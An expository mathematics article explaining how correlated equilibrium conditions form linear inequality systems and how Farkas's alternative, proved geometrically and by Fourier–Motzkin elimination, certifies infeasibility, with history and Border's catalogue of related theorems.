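# Farkas's Alternative and Border's Theorem: Deciding Whether Linear Equilibrium Conditions Can Be Met

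## Background: equilibrium conditions as linear inequalities

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several people do at once. Its central notion is equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player gains by deviating alone. In a game with finitely many players and actions, one common kind, the correlated equilibrium, is a probability distribution that satisfies a list of linear inequalities. Whether some equilibrium has a given property then depends on whether a linear system (finitely many linear equations and inequalities in finitely many unknowns) is feasible, meaning that it has at least one solution. Farkas's alternative, the basic theorem on feasibility, guarantees that every infeasible system has a compact proof of its infeasibility, a list of multipliers for the constraints called a dual certificate. The economist Kim Border collected the theorem's many variants,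 and the theorem also yields a result of his own about auctions.

### Games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite set of actions. The players choose their actions at the same time. An action profile lists one action for each player, and it determines each player's payoff, a number that the player wants to maximize. A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over that player's own actions. When players use mixed strategies, each wants to maximize their expected payoff.

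Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced the standard solution concept. One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second, and an equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) has the wording that textbooks still follow, in which each player's mixed strategy maximizes that player's payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. In both papers, Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium by using fixed-point theorems, which are results from topology that guarantee that certain transformations leave at least one point where it is.

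The following example is adapted from a game in *In Search of Lost Correlation* (Chambers, Cugnon de Sévricourt and Turansick, 2026). One player, "row", picks T or B, and the other, "column", picks L or M. The original game gives column a third action, which this example omits because it always gives a payoff of 0 and occurs in no equilibrium. Each cell shows row's payoff first.

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
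| **T** | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players want to match, and both prefer TL to BM. Both profiles are Nash equilibria, since a player who switches alone from either one gets 0. In a third equilibrium, row plays T with probability 1/10 and column plays L with probability 1/10. Against row's strategy, column expects 9 × 1/10 from L and 1 × 9/10 from M. These are equal, so column has no reason to switch, and the same calculation applies to row. Each player's expected payoff is then 9/10, less than the 1 each gets at BM.

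### Correlated equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, players randomize separately. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, allowed them to act on random events that several players observe, possibly only in part. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective of the same title, note that correlated equilibrium was something of a by-product. Aumann was mainly interested in random devices whose odds people disagree about, such as horse races, and the term "correlated equilibrium" first appeared in a paper by Robert Rosenthal, also in 1974.

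We can picture a correlated equilibrium using a mediator, who draws an action profile from a probability distribution q that everyone knows and privately tells each player only that player's own part of it. Farina's (2024) lecture notes, in *Setting and equilibria*, describe the mediator as trusted and able to recommend behavior but not enforce it. The distribution q is a correlated equilibrium if no player, on hearing a recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else while the others obey theirs.

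In the game above, the mediator could toss a fair coin and recommend T and L on heads, and B and M on tails. The player who hears T knows that the other heard L, and obeys. Each player's average payoff is 5. The players cannot reproduce this by randomizing independently, because they would sometimes play TM or BL.

Coordinating players with a coin toss does not make every arrangement stable. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, takes a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. If a coin toss decided which player defects, each would get 3 on average. This arrangement is unstable because the player assigned to cooperate always does better by defecting.

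Private recommendations can achieve more than a public coin. Another of Aumann's examples is the game of "chicken", with these payoffs:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator chooses among (top, left), (top, right) and (bottom, left) with probability 1/3 each. If row hears "top", column is equally likely to have heard "left" or "right", so obeying gives row (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and switching to bottom gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. If row hears "bottom", column must have heard "left", so obeying gives row 7 and switching to top gives 6. Row therefore obeys in both cases, and column does too because the game is symmetric. Each player averages 5. The Nash equilibria give (2, 7), (7, 2) and (4⅔, 4⅔), and no weighted average of these gives both players 5.

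Real groups seldom have a mediator, and Aumann's original version had none. In the 1974 paper's form of this example, a device draws A, B or C, row learns only whether it was A, and column learns only whether it was C. The players choose their own responses to what they learn, and the outcome is the same three-way distribution. According to Forges and Ray, a mediator who recommends actions directly can reproduce the distribution that results from any private signals. In 1987 Aumann gave a second justification for the concept. If the players start from the same beliefs about the world, and each always does what is best given his or her own information, then an outside observer will find that their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. This result depends heavily on the assumption of shared starting beliefs, and Aumann discusses at length what happens without it.

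### From conditional payoffs to linear inequalities

The definition speaks of what a player expects after hearing a recommendation, and such an expectation involves a conditional probability, which is a fraction. The fraction turns out to be harmless. Write q(TL) for the probability that the mediator draws TL, and likewise for the other profiles. Row hears T with probability q(TL) + q(TM). Having heard it, row assigns probability

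q(TL) / (q(TL) + q(TM))

to column's having heard L, and the rest to M. Obeying pays 9 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its conditional expected payoff is

9q(TL) / (q(TL) + q(TM)).

Switching to B pays 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an expected

q(TM) / (q(TL) + q(TM)).

Row obeys if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Both have the same positive denominator, and multiplying through by it leaves

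9q(TL) ≥ q(TM).

The condition is linear in q because no unknown multiplies or divides another. If row never hears T, the denominator is zero and the derivation does not apply, but the final inequality still holds because both sides are zero.

Aumann carries out the same step for any two-player game, and it works for any number of players. Let uᵢ be player i's payoff, aᵢ the recommended action, a′ᵢ some other action of the same player, and a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone else. The incentive inequality for that pair of actions is

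Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ. The bracket is what player i loses by switching when the others play a₋ᵢ, a fixed number that anyone can read off the payoff table. A player with k actions contributes k(k − 1) of these inequalities. In the game with T, B, L and M there are four:

| Recommendation | Alternative | Incentive inequality |
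|---|---|---|
| row hears T | B | 9q(TL) ≥ q(TM) |
| row hears B | T | q(BM) ≥ 9q(BL) |
| column hears L | M | 9q(TL) ≥ q(BL) |
| column hears M | L | q(BM) ≥ 9q(TM) |

The last line, for instance, means that M is worth playing only if BM is at least nine times as likely as TM, because column loses nine times as much from a missed match at TL as from one at BM. The remaining conditions are that the four probabilities are nonnegative and add up to 1. Without the requirement that they add up to 1, setting all four to zero would satisfy every other condition.

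With a different payoff table, the inequalities can reduce to comparisons between probabilities. In the version of chicken in von Stengel's slides, *Correlated Equilibria*, neither profile on one diagonal of the table may be more likely than either profile on the other diagonal. Von Stengel also notes that linearity makes it easy to find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

Nash equilibria satisfy the same incentive inequalities. They are the correlated equilibria in which the players' actions are statistically independent, and independence is what spoils the linearity. In the 2×2 game it amounts to the extra condition

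q(TL) · q(BM) = q(TM) · q(BL),

in which unknowns multiply each other. The fair coin between TL and BM shows the difference. Each of those two profiles is a Nash equilibrium, and any linear inequality that holds at two points also holds at every weighted average of them, so the coin toss passes all four tests. It fails the product condition, with 1/4 on the left and 0 on the right.

The correlated equilibria of a finite game therefore form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents or holes. Farina recounts that the set of Nash equilibria can have holes even with two players. Some three-player games have rational payoffs, but all their Nash equilibria involve irrational probabilities. A game with rational payoffs always has a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, which a computer can write down exactly.

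### What would prove that no equilibrium fits?

Suppose an analyst knows how often each player takes each action, but not which actions occurred together. Chambers and colleagues mention a regulator who can see each firm's history of bids in procurement auctions, but not the joint history, which is confidential. A player's marginal is how often that player takes each action.

If row plays T 46 percent of the time and column plays M 60 percent of the time, they could be playing the correlated equilibrium that assigns probability 0.40 to TL, 0.06 to TM, 0.54 to BM, and 0 to BL. These probabilities give the right frequencies, since 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 and 0.06 + 0.54 = 0.60. They also satisfy the four incentive inequalities, the last with equality because 0.54 = 9 × 0.06. This quick check proves that the conditions can be met, regardless of how the probabilities were found.

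Chambers and colleagues pose a case for this game in which row plays T half the time and column plays M three quarters of the time. If the two act independently, TM and BM each have probability 3/8, and column's condition for M fails because 3/8 is far less than 27/8. But this rules out only one distribution. Moving a little probability from TM and BL to TL and BM gives another with the same frequencies, and there are infinitely many such distributions, one of which might work. Testing them one at a time can't establish that none does, so proving that the system is infeasible requires an argument that covers them all at once.

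With four unknowns, algebra by hand would show whether the system has a solution. But the number of unknowns grows quickly: ten players with ten actions each have ten billion action profiles. Whenever the system has no solution, Farkas's alternative guarantees a proof of infeasibility that a reader can check without repeating the search. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, writes that a solution of a second, "dual" system "certifies the infeasibility" of the first.

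### Farkas, Border and the names of the theorems

Gyula Farkas (1847–1930) was a Hungarian mathematician and physicist. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Gyula Farkas*, he went to Pest to study law and music but made a career of neither. Besides his theory of linear inequalities, he worked on mechanics. The profile *Gyula Farkas* from INFORMS, the operations research society, credits him with a necessary condition for the equilibrium of a mechanical system whose states must obey inequalities. His theorem reached the founders of linear programming through game theory. In an account quoted by Farina, George Dantzig recalls visiting John von Neumann in October 1947 and describing his new optimization problem. Von Neumann responded with an impromptu lecture of an hour and a half, and Dantzig first heard of Farkas's lemma during that visit.

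"Farkas's lemma" is still the more common name, but Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, prefers "Farkas's alternative". He uses "alternative" in the dictionary sense of a choice between two things, "either of which may be chosen, but not both". Here the two things are a solution of the system and a dual certificate. Border adds that people attach Farkas's name to more than one version of the result, and that Farkas proved a hybrid of two of them in 1902, in a German paper signed "Julius Farkas".

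Two works by the late Caltech economist Kim Border are easy to confuse in this literature. The first is "Alternative Linear Inequalities", a set of unpublished notes that became a popular reference. Some papers cite Farkas's alternative by its number in these notes, and Chambers and colleagues cite it as "Theorem 38 in Border (2013)". The second is a result he derived in 1991, usually called "Border's theorem", which Caltech's obituary describes as limiting what can be done in auctions. Ball's short paper presents the auction result as an application of theorems of the alternative and cites the notes as a reference for those theorems.

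## Farkas's alternative: what it says and why it is true

### Equations with nonnegative unknowns

In its basic form, Farkas's alternative is about linear equations whose unknowns may not be negative. Let A be a matrix with m rows and n columns, and let b be a list of m numbers. Exactly one of these two systems has a solution:

Ax = b, x ≥ 0

yA ≥ 0, y·b < 0.

The unknowns are the n entries of x in the upper system and the m entries of y in the lower one. An inequality such as x ≥ 0 applies to every entry, and y·b is y₁b₁ + … + yₘbₘ.

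The entries of y are weights, one for each equation. Take the equations

x₁ + x₂ = 0

x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.

Multiplying the upper equation by 2 and the lower one by −1, then adding the results, eliminates x₂ and leaves x₁ = −1, so the equations have no nonnegative solution. In the notation of the theorem, the multipliers form the vector y = (2, −1), with yA = (1, 0) and y·b = −1. This y is a dual certificate of infeasibility, which anyone can check by repeating the addition.

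The easy half of the theorem is that the two systems can't both have solutions. If they did, then

yAx ≥ 0, because neither yA nor x has a negative entry, and

yAx = y·b < 0, because Ax = b.

The hard half is to show that suitable weights exist whenever Ax = b has no nonnegative solution. This is a strong claim because it means that weighting and adding the equations is always enough to refute an unsolvable linear system, without other methods such as squaring an equation or splitting the problem into cases. Border credits this view of such theorems to Harold Kuhn, who summed it up for ordinary linear equations by saying that a system has a solution unless weighting and adding its equations produces a contradiction.

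### The mixed form

Equilibrium conditions combine an equation (the probabilities add up to 1) with incentive inequalities and nonnegative unknowns. They call for a mixed form of the theorem, in which exactly one of these systems has a solution:

Ax = b, Bx ≤ c, x ≥ 0

pA + qB ≥ 0, q ≥ 0, p·b + q·c < 0.

Here p holds the multipliers for the equations and q those for the inequalities. (This q is not the mediator's probability distribution.)

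The mixed form follows from the equality form by a standard trick. For each inequality in Bx ≤ c, introduce a new unknown equal to the amount by which the left side falls short of the right. These "slack variables" form a list z, and Bx ≤ c means the same as Bx + z = c with z ≥ 0. The whole system now consists of equations in nonnegative unknowns:

Ax = b

Bx + z = c

x ≥ 0, z ≥ 0.

We can apply the equality form to this system by splitting the weights y into p for the upper block of equations and q for the lower block. For the columns that belong to x, the condition that yA has no negative entry becomes pA + qB ≥ 0. For the columns that belong to z, it becomes q ≥ 0, because each has a single 1 in the lower block and zeros elsewhere. The condition y·b < 0 becomes p·b + q·c < 0.

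q is restricted because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so inequalities pointing the same way can only take nonnegative weights, while an equation can take a weight of either sign. Ball notes that, in general, the more restrictive a condition is, the easier it is to contradict and the more freedom its multiplier has.

Conversions also work in the other direction. Von Stengel (2023), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, replaces an equation with two opposite inequalities, and an unknown that can take either sign with the difference of two nonnegative unknowns. He uses these substitutions to derive three common versions of Farkas's lemma from one another. Versions with strict inequalities need another idea, which the next section explains.

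As an example, suppose two action profiles have probabilities x₁ and x₂. One condition makes the first profile at least twice as likely as the second, and another gives the second a probability of at least one half:

x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0

x₂ ≥ 1/2.

Both unknowns are nonnegative. Multiply the three lines by −1, 1 and 3 and add them:

(−x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ − 2x₂) + 3x₂ ≥ −1 + 0 + 3/2.

Everything on the left cancels, leaving 0 ≥ 1/2, so the system is infeasible.

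Matching the mixed form exactly requires rewriting the two inequalities as −x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ −1/2. The multipliers are then p = 1 and q = (1, 3), and the contradiction becomes 0 ≤ −1/2. The equation's multiplier changes sign because the inequalities are reversed. Incentive inequalities, which have the form "≥ 0", need the same adjustment.

### Why certificates exist: a proof by geometry

Another way to read Ax = b is column by column. If a₁, …, aₙ are the columns of A, then the system asks for nonnegative weights with

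x₁a₁ + … + xₙaₙ = b.

Such combinations form a cone C, a set that contains the origin and the whole ray from the origin through each of its other points. The system is feasible exactly when b lies in C. If b lies outside C, Border uses a separating hyperplane, a flat surface with the cone on one side and b on the other. We can construct one directly for a cone.

Let z be the point of C nearest to b, and set y = z − b. This arrow is not zero, since b is outside the cone. Take any point w of C. For every t ≥ 0 the point z + tw is also in the cone, so it is no closer to b than z is:

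|y + tw|² ≥ |y|², which simplifies to 2t(y·w) + t²|w|² ≥ 0.

If y·w were negative, the left side would be negative for small positive t. So y·w ≥ 0 for every w in C. Each column of A is in C, so yA ≥ 0.

It remains to check b. Shrinking z slightly towards the origin also stays inside the cone, and the same comparison of distances gives y·z ≤ 0. We already know that y·z ≥ 0, so y·z = 0. Since b = z − y,

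y·b = y·z − y·y = −|y|² < 0.

In the first example the columns are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and b = (0, 1). The point of the cone nearest to b is (2/5, 4/5), on the ray through (1, 2). Subtracting b from this point gives y = (2/5, −1/5), which is the earlier certificate (2, −1) divided by 5. Any positive multiple of a certificate is also a certificate.

The argument assumes that the cone has a nearest point, which is true if the cone is closed, meaning that it contains every point that its own points approach. A cone with finitely many generating columns is always closed, by Carathéodory's theorem. In von Stengel's wording, any b that the columns can reach with nonnegative weights can be reached this way using only linearly independent columns, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If the columns in use are dependent, some combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, adds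 up to zero. We can add multiples of that combination without moving the point until one of the weights falls to zero, then drop that column and repeat.

When columns are linearly independent, each point in the cone they generate has only one set of weights, and those weights change continuously as the point moves. If a sequence of points in the cone converges, the weights also converge, and their limits are nonnegative. Each set of independent columns therefore generates a closed cone. There are only finitely many such sets, so the union of their cones is also closed.

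### Why certificates exist: a proof by elimination

The geometric proof shows that a certificate exists, but not how it arises from the original conditions. Fourier–Motzkin elimination shows how, using only elementary algebra. It removes unknowns from a system of inequalities one at a time, much as school algebra does for equations. Ball uses it to prove the theorem for systems of the form Ax ≤ b, where the unknowns can have either sign. This covers the other forms because an equation is equivalent to two opposite inequalities, and xⱼ ≥ 0 is equivalent to −xⱼ ≤ 0.

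To eliminate x₁, we sort the inequalities by the sign of its coefficient. For fixed values of the other unknowns, an inequality with a positive coefficient sets an upper bound on x₁, and one with a negative coefficient sets a lower bound. The rest don't involve x₁. A suitable x₁ exists exactly when every lower bound is at most every upper bound. So we replace the inequalities that contain x₁ with new ones, "this lower bound ≤ that upper bound", one for each pair of a lower and an upper bound. The new system has one fewer unknown, and it is feasible exactly when the old one is.

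Each new inequality is a nonnegative combination of two old ones. Suppose the upper bound comes from

αx₁ + (other terms) ≤ β

and the lower bound from

−δx₁ + (other terms) ≤ γ,

where α and δ are positive. Divide the first line by α and the second by δ, and add them. The x₁ terms cancel, and what remains is the new inequality. The weights 1/α and 1/δ are both positive.

Now apply this to the example with multipliers −1, 1 and 3. The equation x₁ + x₂ = 1 splits into x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. There is only one upper bound on x₁, namely 1 − x₂, and each lower bound pairs with it:

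| Lower bound on x₁ | Source of the lower bound | New inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| 2x₂ | x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0 | 3x₂ ≤ 1 |
| 0 | x₁ ≥ 0 | x₂ ≤ 1 |

The conditions x₂ ≥ 1/2 and x₂ ≥ 0 carry over unchanged. We then eliminate x₂ by comparing each of its lower bounds, 1/2 and 0, with each of its upper bounds, 1/3 and 1. One of the four comparisons, 1/2 ≤ 1/3, is false.

Tracing that failure back gives the multipliers. Adding x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 (from the equation) to −x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0 (the condition x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0 rewritten) gives 3x₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts three times x₂ ≥ 1/2. The contradiction uses the equation once, the condition x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ 0 once, and x₂ ≥ 1/2 three times. These are the multipliers from before, apart from the minus sign on the equation, which appears when all the inequalities are written with ≥.

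The general proof runs the same way. Once every unknown is gone, only statements of the form 0 ≤ (some number) remain. If all of them are true, the system is feasible, and we can recover a solution by working backwards, giving each unknown in turn a value between its bounds. If one of them is false, it is a nonnegative combination of inequalities that are themselves nonnegative combinations of earlier ones, and so on back to the start. Combining all these weights gives a single list λ with

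λ ≥ 0, λA = 0, λ·b < 0.

Ball records each step as a matrix with no negative entries, which multiplies the current system. The certificate is the row of the final product that yields the false statement.

The equality form now follows. If Ax = b, x ≥ 0 is infeasible, elimination gives nonnegative weights λ⁺ for Ax ≤ b, λ⁻ for −Ax ≤ −b, and μ for −x ≤ 0. The unknowns cancel in the weighted sum, so (λ⁺ − λ⁻)A − μ = 0, and the right-hand side, (λ⁺ − λ⁻)·b, is negative. Setting y = λ⁺ − λ⁻ gives yA = μ ≥ 0 and y·b < 0.

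Elimination is a poor method for large systems. Border (2019) notes in *Polyhedra and polytopes* that one step can turn n inequalities into roughly n²/4. For example, ten upper bounds and ten lower bounds become a hundred inequalities. If these split evenly into upper and lower bounds on the next variable, the next step produces 2,500. Practical software uses better algorithms, which a later section covers.

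Joseph Fourier used the method in 1826 to reduce a particular system in three unknowns to a system in two. Lloyd Dines in 1919 and Theodore Motzkin in 1934 turned it into a general test for feasibility, and Kuhn used it to prove Farkas's theorem in 1956. For years people called it Motzkin elimination. Border quotes George Dantzig and Curtis Eaves, who blamed the later addition of Fourier's name on the "odd grave-digging custom of looking for artifacts in long forgotten papers".

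### Rational certificates and other number systems

Elimination uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and comparison, so it produces only rational numbers when A and b are rational. If such a system is infeasible, it therefore has a certificate with rational entries, and multiplying the certificate by a common denominator makes them whole numbers. If the system is feasible, it has a rational solution, because when we substitute back we can set each unknown to one of its bounds or to the midpoint between two.

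This means that, for a game with rational payoffs, a question about correlated equilibria with rational data has an answer that can be written down exactly, whether it is yes or no. This is not guaranteed for Nash equilibria in games with three or more players.

The same reasoning works in any ordered field, a number system with the four arithmetic operations and an ordering that respects them. *Elementary derivations of some results of linear optimization* (Grinberg, 2017) mentions the numbers a + b√2, with a and b rational, as an example. The geometric proof doesn't carry over as directly because it takes limits, and a sequence of rational numbers can approach a limit that isn't rational.

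Grinberg's proofs avoid limits and are constructive for rational numbers, but not for real numbers. If we know a real number only through better and better approximations, we may never find out whether it is exactly zero. This also affects elimination, which begins by sorting coefficients into positive, negative and zero.

Several groups have checked the theorem by computer at this level of generality. Dvorak and Kolmogorov (2024), in *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions*, proved it in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. One of their versions covers number systems in which ab and ba can differ. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) lists earlier proofs for ordered fields in two other systems, Isabelle and Rocq, including one by Sakaguchi that uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

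### What goes wrong with infinitely many columns

Both proofs rely on there being finitely many unknowns. To see what happens otherwise, extend the two columns (1, 1) and (1, 2) to an infinite list, (1, n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and keep b = (0, 1). The equations are now

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = 0

x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … = 1.

Since no unknown can be negative, the upper equation forces them all to be zero. The lower equation then fails, so the system has no solution. It has no certificate either. A certificate would be a pair y = (s, t) with s + nt ≥ 0 for every n and y·b = t < 0. But if t is negative, s + nt is negative once n is large enough, however large s is.

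If we stop the list at column N, the theorem applies again, and (N, −1) is a certificate. Its product with column (1, n) is N − n, which is never negative, and its product with b is −1. Each additional column requires a larger first entry relative to the size of the second, so no single pair works for every column.

The infinite list generates a cone that isn't closed. It contains the origin and all points (u, v) with v ≥ u > 0, a wedge between the diagonal and the vertical axis that leaves out the axis itself above the origin. The point b = (0, 1) lies on the missing edge. Giving column n the weight 1/n produces (1/n, 1), which approaches b as n grows, so no line can put b strictly on one side and the whole cone on the other. This failure can't occur when the cone is closed. The web page *Farkas Lemma* states a version for any closed convex cone, whether or not finitely many columns generate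 it.

Dvorak and Kolmogorov prove a version of Farkas's alternative that allows infinitely many equations as long as the number of unknowns is finite. With n unknowns, at most n + 1 equations can be linearly independent, counting their right-hand sides, and the others follow from these. The alternative can fail with infinitely many inequalities, because each one needs its own slack variable, which makes the number of unknowns infinite. For example, no number x satisfies x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2, x ≥ 3 and so on, yet any finite selection of these conditions is satisfiable, so no finite combination can produce a contradiction. This problem doesn't arise in a finite game, which has finitely many action profiles and incentive inequalities.

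### From mechanics to linear programming

Farkas came to inequalities through physics. Farkas (1902), in *Theorie der einfachen Ungleichungen*, opened by saying that a natural, systematic treatment of mechanics had to start from an inequality principle due to Fourier and later Gauss, and that the necessary theory of linear inequalities had been almost entirely missing. Prekopa (1978), in *On the Development of Optimization Theory*, traces the background. Johann Bernoulli stated in 1717 that the forces on a system at equilibrium do no total work in any small possible movement. In 1798 Fourier pointed out that bodies often rest against obstacles without being attached to them. A block on a table, for example, can move up but not down. In such cases the applied forces must do zero or negative work in every small movement the obstacles allow.

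Let X be the applied force, and suppose the obstacles allow the small movements d with gᵢ·d ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M. Fourier's principle then requires X·d ≤ 0 for all of these movements. Farkas proved that this happens exactly when there are nonnegative numbers λᵢ with

X + λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M = 0.

Each term λᵢgᵢ is the force from one obstacle, and together these forces balance the applied force. For a block of weight w on a table, λ = w. The multipliers can't be negative because an obstacle, like the table, can only push.

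This is the equality form of Farkas's alternative, with the vectors gᵢ as columns and −X as b. Either the obstacles can balance the load, or the body can start to move in an allowed direction in which the applied forces do positive work. That direction is the dual certificate. Antoine-Augustin Cournot had published the equilibrium equations in 1827, but Prekopa regards Cournot's version as a conjecture that Farkas later proved. Modern treatments add a condition on the obstacles to justify replacing curved surfaces with flat ones.

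The proof took Farkas more than one attempt. Gurka (2008), in *Farkas Gyula munkásságának megújuló hatásai*, dates the first statement of the theorem to an 1894 paper on Fourier's principle. According to Prekopa, the first published proof had a gap. It relied on a procedure much like the dual simplex method, a modern algorithm for linear programming, which can loop forever. Farkas gave a complete proof in 1896 and later a simpler one, which he included in the 1902 paper. Hermann Minkowski reached similar results independently at about the same time. A review of Kjeldsen's history of the subject, *Different motivations and goals in the historical development…* (2002), credits Alfréd Haar with the first proof by convexity, about twenty years later. The geometric argument above takes the same approach.

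The paper became famous only around 1950, when Kuhn and Albert Tucker were working out optimality conditions for nonlinear problems with inequality constraints. According to a story Gurka relays from Prekopa, they were stuck because they needed a result on linear inequalities, so Tucker sent Kuhn to the library, where he soon found Farkas's paper. Farkas had needed the theorem for much the same purpose, since a mechanical system whose forces come from a potential settles where that potential is smallest.

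Linear programming, the problem Dantzig had described to von Neumann in 1947, asks for the largest value of c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0. Suppose some weights y ≥ 0 satisfy yA ≥ c. Then

c·x ≤ yAx ≤ y·b,

so weighting and adding the constraints proves that no solution can exceed y·b. The duality theorem of linear programming states that if such weights exist and the constraints are feasible, the best of these bounds equals the largest value of c·x. Von Stengel derives this from Farkas's lemma by treating "x and y are feasible and y·b ≤ c·x" as one linear system and showing that a certificate against it would lead to a contradiction. He also derives Farkas's lemma from duality. The link with von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games is less direct, and it comes up again with dominated strategies.

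## Border's collection of alternatives and how to choose among them

Farkas's alternative handles equations and weak inequalities (≤ or ≥). Questions about equilibrium often add a strict inequality. In the game with actions T, B, L and M, for instance, TM can occur in a correlated equilibrium only if the incentive inequalities have a solution with q(TM) > 0. Chambers and colleagues note that Nau and McCardle answered this kind of question in 1990, and a later section covers their result.

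We can replace the condition q(TM) > 0 with a weak inequality if we first rescale the probabilities. Without rescaling, q(TM) ≥ 0 would be true of every solution, and if no solution had q(TM) ≥ 0.01, one with a smaller positive probability might still exist. The incentive inequalities have zero on the right, so multiplying all the probabilities by the same positive number doesn't affect them. We can therefore set aside the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and look for nonnegative weights that give TM at least 1. The weights 1/9 for TL, 1 for TM, 0 for BL and 9 for BM satisfy all four inequalities. Dividing them by their total, 91/9, gives the probabilities 1/91, 9/91, 0 and 81/91, so TM can occur.

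Strict inequalities also allow a new kind of proof that a system has no solution. For example, adding x₁ − x₂ > 0 to x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0. Both right-hand sides are zero, so this is a contradiction only because the first inequality is strict. Farkas's alternative doesn't cover such proofs directly, which is why there are so many related theorems.

### The versions in Border's notes

Border uses three relations between a vector v and zero:

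- v ≥ 0 means that no entry is negative.
- v > 0 means that v is semipositive, with no negative entry and at least one positive entry.
- v ≫ 0 means that every entry is positive.

In each row of the table, exactly one of the two systems has a solution.

| Name | Unknowns x | Multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Fredholm | Ax = b | yA = 0, y·b > 0 |
| Farkas, equations | Ax = b, x ≥ 0 | yA ≥ 0, y·b < 0 |
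| Farkas, inequalities | Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0 | yA ≥ 0, y·b < 0, y > 0 |
| Farkas, x of any sign | Ax ≤ b | yA = 0, y·b < 0, y > 0 |
| Farkas, mixed | Ax = b, Bx ≤ c, x ≥ 0 | yA + zB ≥ 0, z ≥ 0, y·b + z·c < 0 |
| Gordan | Ax ≫ 0 | yA = 0, y > 0 |
| Ville | Ax ≫ 0, x ≥ 0 | yA ≤ 0, y > 0 |
| Stiemke | Ax > 0 | yA = 0, y ≫ 0 |
| Motzkin | Ax ≫ 0, Bx ≥ 0, Cx = 0 | yA + zB + wC = 0, y > 0, z ≥ 0 |
| Motzkin, integer | the same, with A, B and C rational | the same, with whole-number multipliers |
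| Morris | Ax ≥ 0, and for some set S in a given family, every entry of Ax in S is positive | yA = 0, y ≥ 0, and for every set S in the family, some entry of y in S is positive |

The Fredholm alternative applies to ordinary linear equations. Ivar Fredholm proved it for integral equations in 1903, and some authors call the finite version Gale's theorem. Since the unknowns can have either sign, the multipliers must make the coefficients on each unknown cancel exactly.

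Border (2020), in *The uses of alternatives in economic theory*, applies Paul Gordan's 1873 alternative to consumer choice. Suppose we observe which item a person picks from various sets, and we want a utility function u that gives each chosen item a higher value than the rejected ones. Each comparison requires u(chosen) − u(rejected) > 0, which is one row of Au ≫ 0. If no such function exists, there are nonnegative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted rows of A sum to zero. This can only happen if the choices contain a cycle. For example, if a person picks coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee, the three inequalities add up to 0 > 0.

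In Erich Stiemke's 1915 alternative, Ax need only be semipositive, but every multiplier must be positive. Suppose the entries of Ax are x₁, −x₁ and x₂. They can't all be positive, because the multipliers y = (1, 1, 0) cancel x₁. But this y doesn't rule out a semipositive Ax, because it gives the third entry zero weight. Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 makes Ax = (0, 0, 1), which is semipositive.

Jean Ville's alternative is Gordan's with nonnegative unknowns. Theodore Motzkin's theorem combines strict inequalities, weak inequalities and equations, all with zero on the right-hand side. According to *Different motivations and goals in the historical development of the theory*, Motzkin's thesis generalized a "disguised" theorem of Gordan's.

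In the integer version of Motzkin's theorem, each multiplier counts how many times to write down a constraint. *The uses of alternatives* has an example that concerns a question of Bruno de Finetti's. Suppose a person ranks events by likelihood in a way that meets some natural conditions. For example, adding the same new outcomes to two events doesn't change which is likelier. Must some probability agree with the ranking? Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five outcomes, which includes these comparisons:

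| More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|
| a | b or d |
| c or d | a or b |
| b or e | a or d |
| a, b or d | c or e |

If a probability agreed with all four lines, the left column's probabilities would sum to more than the right column's. But each column contains a, b and d twice and c and e once, so the sums are equal. The certificate uses each comparison once. Economists also use versions with rational multipliers, as in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021).

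Stephen Morris's alternative, from a 1994 paper on trade between people with different beliefs, covers a choice among several systems, one for each set S in a family of sets of rows. If none of the systems has a solution, Motzkin's theorem provides a certificate for each set S, with a positive multiplier on at least one row in S. The sum of these certificates is a single certificate that covers every set. If the family contains only the set of all rows, the result is Gordan's alternative. If it contains each row as a separate set, the result is Stiemke's.

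Border's chapter also includes a theorem by Albert Tucker that is useful for questions about a single unknown. For each i, either Ax = 0 has a solution x ≥ 0 with xᵢ > 0, or some y satisfies yA ≥ 0 with the i-th entry of yA positive.

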